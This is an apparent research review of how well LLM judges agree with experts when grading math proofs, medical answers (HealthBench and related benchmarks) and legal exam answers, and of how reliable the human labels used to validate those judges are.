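Experts also disagree with each other about advanced proofs. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), three experts graded five models' solutions to 11 graduate problems in graph theory. For solutions written without special prompting, agreement (kappa) was 0.57 to 0.77 between pairs of experts and 0.48 to 0.51 between each expert and GPT-4o, which was already an old model by then.

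Models can also grade more harshly than people do. In *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 86.7% of their grades for the quality of students' solutions, but a model agreed with the two groups on only 67.3% and 62.7%. The model often found real mistakes but took off more marks for them than the assistants did, and it required steps that the course allowed students to skip.

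### 121 disagreements in 1,000 proofs

Requiring several judges to agree that a proof is correct reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, used three cheap open models to judge Luong's 1,000 graded solutions, counting 6 or 7 points as a pass. The judges saw a reference solution but no marking scheme for the problem. When all three had to pass a proof, their verdict differed from the expert's on 121 proofs, with 45 false acceptances and 76 false rejections. A majority vote would have produced about 107 false acceptances and 30 false rejections.

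Raw agreement under the unanimous rule was 87.9% and kappa was 0.73. The expert had failed about one in seven of the proofs that the rule passed. On a sample of 200, the best cheap judges did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7, and one of them cost a hundredth as much. But no judge was best on every set of proofs. Gemma-4-31B had the lowest kappa of the three on this benchmark and the highest on Ma's proofs.

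Some of the 121 disagreements aren't clear mistakes by the judges. In 32 of the 45 false acceptances, the expert gave 4 or 5 points, but the instructions allowed the judges only 0, 1, 6 or 7. For a mostly correct proof, a judge had to choose between 1 and 6, and 6 is a pass.

Grayzel also had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, re-grade 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the expert on 22 and with the judges on 18. Its decisions often depended on convention, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. This doesn't show how many of the expert labels are wrong, because GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the other models. Experts would have to re-grade the proofs to find out.

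### Planted errors and natural errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested judges on proofs with planted errors. To build their benchmark, Trojan-Bench, they took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, chose target marks at random, and added errors that should bring the solutions down to those marks. Two experts checked and marked the resulting 48 solutions.

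Agreement between the experts' marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.76. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. No model reached 0.70, even when given the reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

These results look much worse than those from the Open Proof Corpus, but the same judge can score differently on the two kinds of test. In the problem about *g*, o3's natural error was to leave out the main argument. Someone planting an error might delete only the reason why every term is positive. A judge that can reproduce the proof may fill in that reason and fail to detect the gap.

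In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) saw judges do this with natural errors too. Some judges repeated a flawed step and approved it, while others invented a missing justification instead of reporting the gap. One of the team's prompts uses this habit, telling the judge to repair the proof and then fail it if the repair was more than trivial. Strictness alone doesn't solve the problem, because a demanding step-by-step prompt led judges to reject many correct proofs.

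Planted errors can also be easier to catch. If the altered proof otherwise matches the reference solution, the judge can find the error by comparing the two. A natural error may occur in an argument very different from the reference, and the judge may miss it for the same reason that another model made it.

Trojan-Bench also has more solutions with middling marks than real competitions, where most solutions get 0–2 or 5–7 points, because its target marks are chosen at random. A judge that is good at pass-or-fail decisions but poor at partial credit will therefore look better on natural errors than on Trojan-Bench.

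DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded too harshly on both kinds of test, by 0.79 points on average in Grayzel's samples and 0.69 on Trojan-Bench. Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B graded too generously on Trojan-Bench, by 1.4 to 2.2 points, even when they had the marking scheme. Researchers can use planted errors to find out which faults a judge misses, but to estimate how often it will be wrong in use, they need natural errors from the kinds of models it will grade.

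### When a computer checks the proof

A proof assistant such as Lean takes a theorem and its proof, written in a formal language, and checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. If the proof passes with no gaps or added axioms, neither a person nor a model has to judge whether the reasoning is valid.

Someone must still check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, if the formal version of the problem about *g* assumed that *g* is a straight line, o3's incomplete solution would be a valid proof of a much weaker theorem.

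Using the wrong number type can be even worse. Suppose the statement defines *g* on the natural numbers instead of the real numbers. The only strictly increasing function that takes every natural number as a value is *g*(*x*) = *x*, and it doesn't satisfy the equation. No function meets the conditions, so Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion about *g*, such as *g*(*x*) = 5*x* or *g*(*x*) = 7*x*. The definitions that the statement uses need to be checked just as carefully.

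A formal proof also doesn't show that the ordinary-language proof it was translated from was sound, because the translator may have fixed errors. Ma and colleagues described automatic translation as brittle in 2025. To mark a student's or a model's written argument, someone still has to grade the original text.

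## Do judges agree with doctors and lawyers?

On medical answers, good model judges agree with a physician about as often as a second physician does. But that is a low standard, and most of the criteria used cover what an answer should do or include, not whether its statements are true. Legal studies are much smaller, and in one, a model judge gave high marks to work that an examining committee had failed.

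### How HealthBench grades an answer

The main source of medical comparisons is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Each of its 5,000 health conversations ends with a message that a model must answer, and physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan, describes the scoring. Each criterion carries points, positive for desirable content and negative for errors and safety risks. The judge sees the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and answers "met" or "not met". The reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the most it could have earned.

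Suppose a user describes chest pain. The rubric gives 9 points for advice to call an ambulance and 6 for advice not to drive, and takes off 8 for a wrong drug dose. A reply that recommends the ambulance, leaves out the advice not to drive and gets the dose wrong scores (9 − 8)/15 = 0.07. If the judge overlooks the wrong dose, the score is 9/15 = 0.60.

Each criterion belongs to one of five groups: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Only the accuracy group is mainly about factual correctness. The wrong dose falls under accuracy, while failing to mention the ambulance falls under completeness.

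### 60,896 physician judgements

HealthBench's developers tested their judge, GPT-4.1, on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply and one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyse the labels: 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements, usually two per case. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against them. The developers reported that agreement between the judge and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same as agreement between physicians. (This can't be raw agreement over the whole set, because the physicians were unanimous on 77.5% of the cases.)

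The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. If every case had two graders, both would have chosen "met" on about 65.8% of cases and "not met" on 11.8%, and they would have disagreed on 22.5%. Their kappa would be 0.36 and their macro-F1 0.68. When one physician marked a criterion as unmet, the other would agree only about half the time. A judge can therefore match physicians on this test and still be unreliable at identifying which criteria a reply failed.

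Newer judges have done about as well. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) ran Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, on the same cases. Its macro-F1 was 0.698, against 0.672 for physicians compared with one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three cheap recent models on a sample of HealthBench. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the physicians' majority verdict on 70.4% of the items, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 79.6%. If the sample had the same share of "met" items as the full set, a judge that marked everything "met" would have scored about 77%.

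These labels cover only 34 general criteria, such as whether a reply asks for missing context or refers an emergency. Borgohain and Mariathas had three models classify the requirements in these criteria as factual, procedural or normative. About 70% were classified as normative, meaning roughly that they state what a good reply should do. This figure is approximate because the three models agreed only moderately, but HealthBench's best-known agreement result clearly does not measure how well a judge detects false medical statements.

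It also doesn't show how a judge will treat criteria written for particular conversations. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had Gemma grade an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, and compared the scores with those OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1. Gemma's score was 6.4 points lower on the general criteria, but 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark, which includes the specific criteria, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest conversations. Checking only the general criteria would therefore have made Gemma look like the stricter judge. The two judges' macro-F1 scores were close, at 0.698 and 0.709, and did not reveal this difference.

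### Clinical soundness on its own

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also reported results for medical soundness separately from other qualities. They used a platform where clinicians write difficult cases and compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. For 576 pairs on which all the clinicians gave the same overall verdict, the team used kappa to measure Gemma's agreement with the clinicians on five narrower questions.

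| Which answer is better on... | Gemma and a clinician | Two clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical soundness | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Safety | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Fit to the clinical setting | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Appropriate confidence | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Clarity and completeness | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Clinical soundness is the criterion closest to factual correctness. The judge's prompt defines it as being correct, evidence-based and consistent with guidelines. Gemma did nearly as well on this criterion as a second clinician. It did worst on safety, where the clinicians also agreed least. These results come from comparing pairs of answers, and a judge can pick the sounder answer without noticing that both contain an error.

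In a small audit of the team's training data, one clinician checked 60 items and rejected 10 (16.7%). Gemma and Gemini 3.6 Flash, used as checkers, found only three of the six factual errors and one of the four hallucinations. Ten errors are too few to estimate a detection rate, but this is one of the few medical checks that deals directly with false statements.

### Why unmet criteria matter

In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) built an assistant that runs offline on a phone and answers questions from nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. To choose a judge for it, Ren ran five models with HealthBench's grading method on 6,853 physician-labelled items. 77% of the criteria were met, the same share as in the full HealthBench set.

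The table covers the items on which the physicians agreed with one another. Of these items, 85.2% were met. The last column is the average of the two before it.

| Judge | Raw agreement | Met criteria marked "met" | Unmet criteria marked "not met" | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.70 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.74 |
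| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.76 |

Raw agreement ranks the judges in almost the wrong order. Llama agreed with physicians most often, but it marked more than half of the unmet criteria as met. For a midwife's assistant, those criteria could include an instruction to refer a bleeding patient. Three of the five judges agreed with physicians less often than a program that always answers "met", although all three were much better at finding unmet criteria.

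GPT-5 was the strongest model of the five and the strictest judge. It marked criteria as met nearly 19 points less often than physicians did, while gpt-oss-120b did so 3.8 points less often. The two models had the same balanced accuracy, so GPT-5 was no worse at telling met from unmet criteria but had a higher threshold for marking them as met. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b because its pass rate was closest to the physicians' and because anyone can run it and reproduce the scores. That choice makes sense for a score that readers will take at face value, though GPT-5's strictness would matter less for ranking assistants.

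In the other medical tests, too, stronger models did not always agree more with clinicians. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the clinicians' overall verdict on 65.5% of Theimer-Lienhard's pairs, while the much smaller Gemma agreed on 76.6%.

### JHealthBench-L

Hisada and colleagues' Japanese benchmark, from November 2026, has 79 conversations and 1,022 criteria. Of the criteria with a group label, 29% concern accuracy, 43% completeness, 16% context awareness, and the rest communication and instruction following. Two physicians independently judged whether one model's replies met the criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 items they both graded, with a kappa of 0.512. These figures imply a chance agreement of 50%, so the replies met roughly half of the criteria, and a judge that always answered "met" would agree with the physicians only about half the time.

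A physician-led review group settled the disagreements, and the team compared nine judge configurations with the final labels. All nine had a higher balanced F1 against those labels than the two physicians had against each other (0.756). Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model run with its reasoning mode off, scored highest at 0.851, with a kappa of 0.70. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.850, and GPT-6.1-Sol scored lowest at 0.795.

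As in the *DocScope* study, the comparison favoured the judges, because the team compared them with settled labels but compared the physicians with each other. Each item has only two possible verdicts, so whenever the physicians disagreed, the final label matched one of them. If the review group left unanimous verdicts alone, the average physician matched the final labels on 75.6 + 24.4/2 = 87.8% of the shared items. With an even mix of verdicts, that is a kappa of about 0.76, slightly better than the best judge's 0.70. This second comparison favours the physicians, because their own verdicts helped to determine the labels. The fairest reading is that the best judges and a single physician perform similarly.

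The study also shows that a judge can apply a criterion correctly and still penalise good advice. When a criterion is faulty, agreement on whether a reply meets it doesn't show whether the reply is right. In one conversation about chest pain, the machine-translated rubric awarded 9 points for giving Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 replies earned them, but 48 did when the criterion gave the Japanese number. Original HealthBench rubrics had faults too. One deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, and another both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for advice to stop a medication.

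*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with physician-written criteria, reports a macro-F1 of 0.81 to 0.84 for its own judge. Its check against physicians is larger than HealthBench's, with 82,500 matched decisions from each of two groups, but it also pools different kinds of criteria.

### Agreement across healthcare studies

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model judges on medical tasks and compared results for the three most common measures of agreement with experts.

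| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The median of 0.83 covers very different tasks, so it doesn't describe a typical medical judge. The highest figure comes from a panel of four models scoring multiple-choice questions based on guidelines, and the lowest from matching medical terms with four possible labels. Agreement tends to be higher on factual tasks. Judges that checked statements in hospital summaries agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements, while agreement was 73% for judges of mental-health counselling, where tone and empathy count for more. Only a minority of the 134 studies reported each measure, and researchers whose judge did badly may have been less likely to publish the figure.

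How a study defines "the expert" can affect the measured agreement more than which judge it tests. In one study in the review, a judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert gets easier as experts are added, because each one gives the judge another answer it could match.

Small changes to the material can also affect how well a judge agrees with humans. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it validated medical concepts, but 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts. The second figure is more relevant because such a judge is meant to catch wrong entries.

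### The same verdict for different reasons

All of these measures count a match whenever the judge and the clinician give the same verdict, even if their reasons differ. DeLucia and colleagues compared the reasons. Their study assessed only completeness, so an entirely true reply could still fail by leaving something out.

When a judge and a clinician both marked a reply incomplete, they identified the same omission in 24.6% of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and did not overlap in 30.2%. For example, a clinician objected that a reply about lifting weights during pregnancy didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's explanation was that the reply lacked a list of symptoms and conditions that should stop someone exercising. Revising the reply to follow the judge's explanation would have made it longer without adding the clinician's warning.

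Another model, GPT-5 Mini, matched the reasons after the researchers labelled a few examples for it, so the percentages are less certain than they look. Some of the mismatch is also expected, since nearly any medical reply leaves out several things and two clinicians might name different ones.

The verdicts themselves were poor. The cleanest evidence comes from 540 replies to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, for which clinicians had recorded each omission and how much harm it could do. The judges would have scored a complete reply above an incomplete one only 49% to 56% of the time, about the same as guessing. Clinicians using those scores to catch 90% of the incomplete replies would still have had to read about 90% of all the replies. The judges did somewhat better on HealthBench, at up to 66%, but the "clinician" verdicts there came from GPT-4.1 applying physicians'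 criteria, so that part of the study partly compares models with a model.

Adding worked examples to the prompt made the judges flag many more replies as incomplete, but did not make them much better at choosing which ones to flag. The same distinction between strictness and skill applies to GPT-5's raw agreement in the Zanzibar study. The three judges were Llama 3.3 70B, a medical model built on an earlier Llama, and GPT-5 Mini, so stronger models might do better. The medical model did no better than the general ones.

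### An examining committee and a judge

The sharpest disagreement in law comes from a test using the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, gave three models the written part, in which candidates draft a judgment from a set of facts. The official committee marked the models' answers. GPT-4o then marked the same answers, and was given the correct legal analysis and criteria taken from the committee's documents.

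Each cell gives the marks for GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, in that order.

| Criterion (maximum) | Committee | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18, 10, 1 | 15, 18, 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5, 8, 4 | 27, 27, 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7, 5, 0 | 10, 9, 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7, 7, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
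| Total (100) | 37, 30, 8 | 88, 90, 85 |

The judge scored all three scripts comfortably above the pass mark of 50, with only 5 points between the best and the worst, compared with 29 points in the committee's scores. The judge and the committee nearly agreed on the language of the stronger models. Almost all of the gap between their scores is in the rows for legal and factual correctness. Claude's script cited articles that don't exist, and GPT-4.1's relied on irrelevant rulings and raised a legal problem that wasn't in the case. For legal provisions, the committee gave 0 out of 30 and the judge gave 28 each time.

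Three scripts and one judge are too few to show how often this happens, and GPT-4o was already an old model. The committee's comments suggest that its members knew they were marking a machine's work, which may have made them harsher. But harshness can't explain why the judge gave almost the same score to a script that the committee thought looked close to a real ruling and one that the committee considered a rough outline.

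In the fire-safety study, by contrast, GPT-4o erred mostly by rejecting correct replies. Chae and colleagues note that their two raters could compare those replies with the official answers without legal training. The study's 88.3% agreement is therefore good evidence of how well GPT-4o can check replies against official answers, but not of how well it agrees with lawyers. A legal judgment several pages long can differ from the reference analysis in many acceptable ways, and the judge grading it has to know which differences are wrong.

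### Other legal studies

Detailed instructions don't remove that difficulty. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, recommends checking each answer against criteria set in advance, partly because law professors often disagree when they mark without a guide. The Polish judge had such criteria and still missed the errors. Pooling judges may help more. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law examinations, cites an earlier study in which three models together agreed with expert marks better than the best single model did, by up to 0.15 in quadratic weighted kappa.

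Some newer studies separate correctness from other qualities. For *GreekBarBench* (2025), two licensed lawyers scored models' answers to 87 bar-examination questions separately for facts, cited articles and analysis, giving 1,305 scored items. For *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), seven Korean lawyers decided, for each of 300 legal issues, whether the model's answer covered the issue and whether its conclusion was right. Researchers can use labels like these to tell whether a judge rewards an answer for raising an issue or for resolving it correctly.

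In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 model-written appeal judgments, and their agreement with the model judge varied widely by criterion. The rank correlation was 0.77 for whether the verdict was consistent, 0.71 for logical reasoning and 0.63 for application of the law, but only 0.45 for consistency with the facts. Kappa for the categorical outcome was 0.45. *AppellateGen* calls the alignment robust, which is fair for the verdict and the reasoning but too strong for the facts.

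*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) is the largest comparison by number of judges. It had 26 models and three trained examiners mark the same 15 Thai bar examination answers, using the same question, grading regulation and model answer. The examiners agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36, while three leading models reached 0.77 with one another. One examiner had read the contested points differently from the other two. Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority reading. Fifteen answers is a small sample, and the models' consistency isn't evidence that the majority was right. Choosing a benchmark's judge for its agreement with such a panel will build the majority's reading of the law into the benchmark's scores.

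## How reliable are the human labels?

When researchers recheck published human labels, they often find that more than one in twenty are wrong. Even a perfect judge would therefore disagree with some of the labels, and some of the errors that validation studies attribute to judges are really annotators' errors. The number is hard to estimate because most rechecks cover only labels that conflicted with a model's output.

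### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Suppose a judge is right on 95% of yes-or-no items and a person on 90%, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%

of items. Anyone who took the person's labels as the truth would think the judge was wrong 14% of the time, nearly three times the real figure. A perfect judge would reach only 90%.

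In practice, a judge's errors are rarely independent of a person's. Suppose the judge is right on 95% of items and the person on 90%. They would agree on 95% of items if all of the judge's mistakes fell on items the person also got wrong, but on only 85% if none did, even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases. A judge that was right on only 90% of items but made exactly the person's mistakes would look better, because it would agree with the person every time. High agreement between two people doesn't show that their labels are correct either, because both may overlook the same errors. Statistical methods can adjust for human error, but only with an estimate of how common it is.

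### Rechecking disputed labels

SAFE's developers used the whole web to recheck a random sample of 100 claims on which SAFE and crowdworkers disagreed. They sided with SAFE on 76 claims, with the crowdworkers on 19 and with neither on 5. Disputed claims made up 28% of the total. If the sample was representative of them, and every undisputed label was right, SAFE would have been right on about 93% of all claims and the crowdworkers on about 77%.

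Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers didn't recheck the claims on which SAFE and the crowdworkers agreed, and both may have been wrong about some of them. The comparison is also a little unfair to the crowdworkers, because they worked from Wikipedia and some of the claims they got wrong may be true but missing from it.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, separated wrong labels from ambiguous ones. They took 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks that test whether a document supports a statement, and had four models grade them. They selected the 344 examples where a model's grade differed from the human label and three judges found the model's reasoning sound. Two of the researchers reviewed each of these examples. The label was wrong in 117 cases and ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in the other 68. At least 6.7% of the 1,749 labels were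 therefore wrong, and at least 9.1% were ambiguous.

Correcting the wrong labels and dropping the ambiguous examples raised the macro-F1 of all nine models by 8 to 13 points. It also moved MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, from second place to fifth. The team excluded the four models that had helped to find the errors, but it rechecked only labels that differed from some model's judgement, so the corrections were still likely to raise models' scores.

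Label error rates vary widely between datasets. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found rates of 6% to 21% in several existing datasets. When a model was more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, the label was a human error over two-thirds of the time. A model's confident disagreement is therefore a good reason to recheck a label, but not to change it automatically. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the examples it checked from two datasets that translate English into formal logic, and correcting those errors raised models' measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points. Writing logical formulas takes technical skill, so that error rate is probably unusually high.

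### Why physicians disagree on HealthBench

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases. To find out why, Borgohain and Mariathas first divided up the variance of the "met" and "not met" labels. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of it and the criterion for 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained.

The remaining 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and ordinary differences between replies, such as whether a reply recommends an ambulance, because the statistical model had no term for the particular reply. With two graders per case, a disagreement rate of 22.5% corresponds to a variance of about 0.225/2 = 0.11, or 62% of the total variance of 0.18. By this rough estimate, physicians' disagreement about the same reply accounts for about 60 of the 81.8 points, and real differences between replies account for the other 22 or so.

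Borgohain and Mariathas then tried to predict which cases graders would disagree on, and mostly failed. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 points, and no two medical specialties differed significantly. Tags that a separate group of physicians had given to some of the conversations showed the clearest effect.

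| Conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Perhaps physicians who don't know the answer can still agree that a reply should admit the uncertainty. Benchmark developers could reduce some of the disagreement by adding the missing details, but the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

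Much of the remaining disagreement may be inconsistency within individual physicians. No physician graded the same case twice, so we can't tell lasting differences of opinion from verdicts that would change on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsies again repeated a diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells) only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's graders are similarly inconsistent, averaging more graders per case will make the labels more reliable, but better criteria won't help much.

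### Averaging bias

Strictly, one unsupported claim makes a summary unfaithful. But most benchmarks collect a single label for the whole summary, and *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) argues that annotators often label a summary faithful if most of it is right.

To test this, they had five open models label each sentence 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful), then combined the labels using either the minimum, which applies the strict rule, or the mean, which gives partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

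On a group of datasets called AggreFact-Other, the mean correlated better for all five judges, by 0.03 to 0.11, and on each of two other benchmarks it correlated better for three of the five. It also correlated better for all five on HaluEval, but we can learn little about annotators from that result because HaluEval's developers assigned the labels when they built it. They counted news sites' own summaries as faithful and versions that a model wrote to contain errors as unfaithful.

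The mean could also do better than the minimum because a single mislabelled sentence can change the minimum. Under the minimum, a judge that mislabels 10% of sentences will wrongly fail 27% of faithful three-sentence summaries (1 − 0.9³). Zhang and colleagues calculated how high the judges' error rates would have to be for this to explain the result. An annotator then labelled 492 sentences without seeing the judges' verdicts, and every judge's error rate was below that level. However, the correlations on AggreFact-Other were all 0.24 or less, so neither rule describes the annotators' behaviour well.

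In AggreFact-Other, all five judges found fault with 40% of the summaries that people had passed, compared with 2% and 7% in the two benchmarks where the correlations were less clear. A manual check gives more direct evidence of errors in the human labels. An annotator reread the sentences that all five judges had rejected in a sample of these summaries from the three benchmarks, and confirmed 37 of 51 as unfaithful. The annotator looked only at flagged sentences, which may have encouraged agreement with the judges.

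The errors are real, but annotators may have overlooked them rather than averaged over them, which would produce much the same labels. Oversights are common. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), researchers reviewed errors that a model had suggested in summaries people had already annotated, and the number of recorded errors rose by 31%. In either case, a judge that applies the strict rule correctly will agree with the labels less than a more forgiving judge will. Labelling each sentence separately should reduce both problems.

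### Labels made after seeing a model's verdict

People miss errors, so it seems sensible to show them a model's objections. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, using two datasets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each summary, quoted any unsupported words and gave a reason. Two of the researchers then rejudged 141 summaries on which the two models and the original label did not all agree. They could see the original label and both models' verdicts and reasons.

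When the two models agreed with each other but not with the original label, the new label matched the models in 70 of 84 cases. On QAGS-C, the new labels raised Gemini's measured accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT's from 86.0% to 90.2%.

The models' reasons may have steered the researchers, and there is good evidence that suggestions can have a large effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers marked the themes in quotes from community discussions. The crowd's majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when annotators worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's proposals. GPT-4's F1 against the crowd's labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels hadn't changed. The themes were open to interpretation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the suggestions made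 the crowd's labels better or worse. Experts checking facts may also be harder to sway.

When GPT alone disagreed with the original label, Atasoy's researchers sided with GPT in only 4 of 22 cases. But Gemini supported the original label in all 22, so the researchers had a model's argument for each side.

Other parts of the procedure also favoured the models. If the two researchers couldn't agree, a majority vote decided, in which the original label, each model and each researcher counted for one vote. So when both models opposed the original label and the researchers were split, the models' side always won 3–2. Nobody rechecked the summaries on which the models and the original label all agreed, so any errors they shared went undetected.

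The new labels may well be better than the old ones, but the study can't show how much of the change came from correcting errors and how much from annotators being persuaded by the model's judgement. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators recorded their own judgement before seeing the model's, which preserves an independent label for every item and shows which labels they later changed.

### Specialists and claims with known answers

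Researchers need claims with known answers to test whether model verdicts correct people or mislead them. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. AI systems wrote long research reports on questions the specialists proposed, and each specialist checked claims from the three reports they felt most confident about.

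A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. For most of these, the researchers had planted an error in a sentence from the reports, such as a misattributed citation or a finding stretched beyond its evidence. The others were narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew they had to pass them to get full pay.

Working alone, the specialists labelled 60.8% of the 143 test claims correctly. This score mostly reflects how often they missed a planted error, because 120 of the claims contained one. Someone who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. Only 27% of the benchmark's other claims were unsupported, so the specialists would not necessarily mislabel 40% of ordinary claims.

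The specialists then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three increasingly strong AI fact-checkers in turn, and the specialists' accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The counts below follow from the percentages Huang and colleagues report, and their total matches the first of these reviews.

| Before the review | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
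| Specialist wrong, AI right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist right, AI wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted most of the AI's valid corrections and resisted most of its mistakes. This is the best evidence that seeing a model's verdict can make labels more accurate, not just closer to the model's. Some of the gain may come from taking a second look, since the specialists reviewed the same claims in every round. The last row also confirms that rechecking only disagreements misses shared errors, since all 16 remained.

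### Choosing a remedy

Adding annotators and taking a majority vote helps when the problem is careless mistakes, but a label can be doubtful for other reasons.

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | An annotator overlooks the wrong date in "*Frankenstein* was published in 1820" | A second annotator, hidden tests and separate labels for each sentence |
| Missing evidence | The annotator's sources don't give the publication date | Better sources, and a record of the passage behind each verdict |
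| Unclear instructions | The rule doesn't cover true details that the reference lacks | A clearer rule, then relabelling |
| Several defensible labels | "*Frankenstein* came out two centuries ago", said 208 years after publication | Let annotators give every label they consider reasonable |

A majority vote can give the wrong label when evidence is hard to find, because two annotators who found nothing can outvote one who found the deciding page. Niwa and colleagues therefore let "supported" or "refuted" override "not settled" in their Japanese benchmark, since only the first two verdicts come with a passage that others can check. This and similar rules decided 98% of the labels without discussion.

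Clearer instructions can't always produce a single right label. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ambiguous tasks, which lack the information needed to choose one interpretation, from vague tasks, where the boundary between correct and incorrect answers is unclear. For example, whether "two centuries ago" is a correct answer depends on how much rounding is acceptable, which hasn't been specified.

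When annotators would accept more than one label, making them choose one hides what they think. Suppose that 40 of 100 annotators would accept only "correct", 20 only "incorrect", and 40 either. If those last 40 all choose "incorrect" when forced to pick, the majority label is "incorrect" by 60 to 40. A judge with the same 40/20/40 split might choose "correct" whenever it would accept either label, and the study would count it as wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proves that the annotators' original views can't be recovered from forced choices alone. It recommends adding a clearly defined "maybe" option or, if that isn't possible, asking for every reasonable label.

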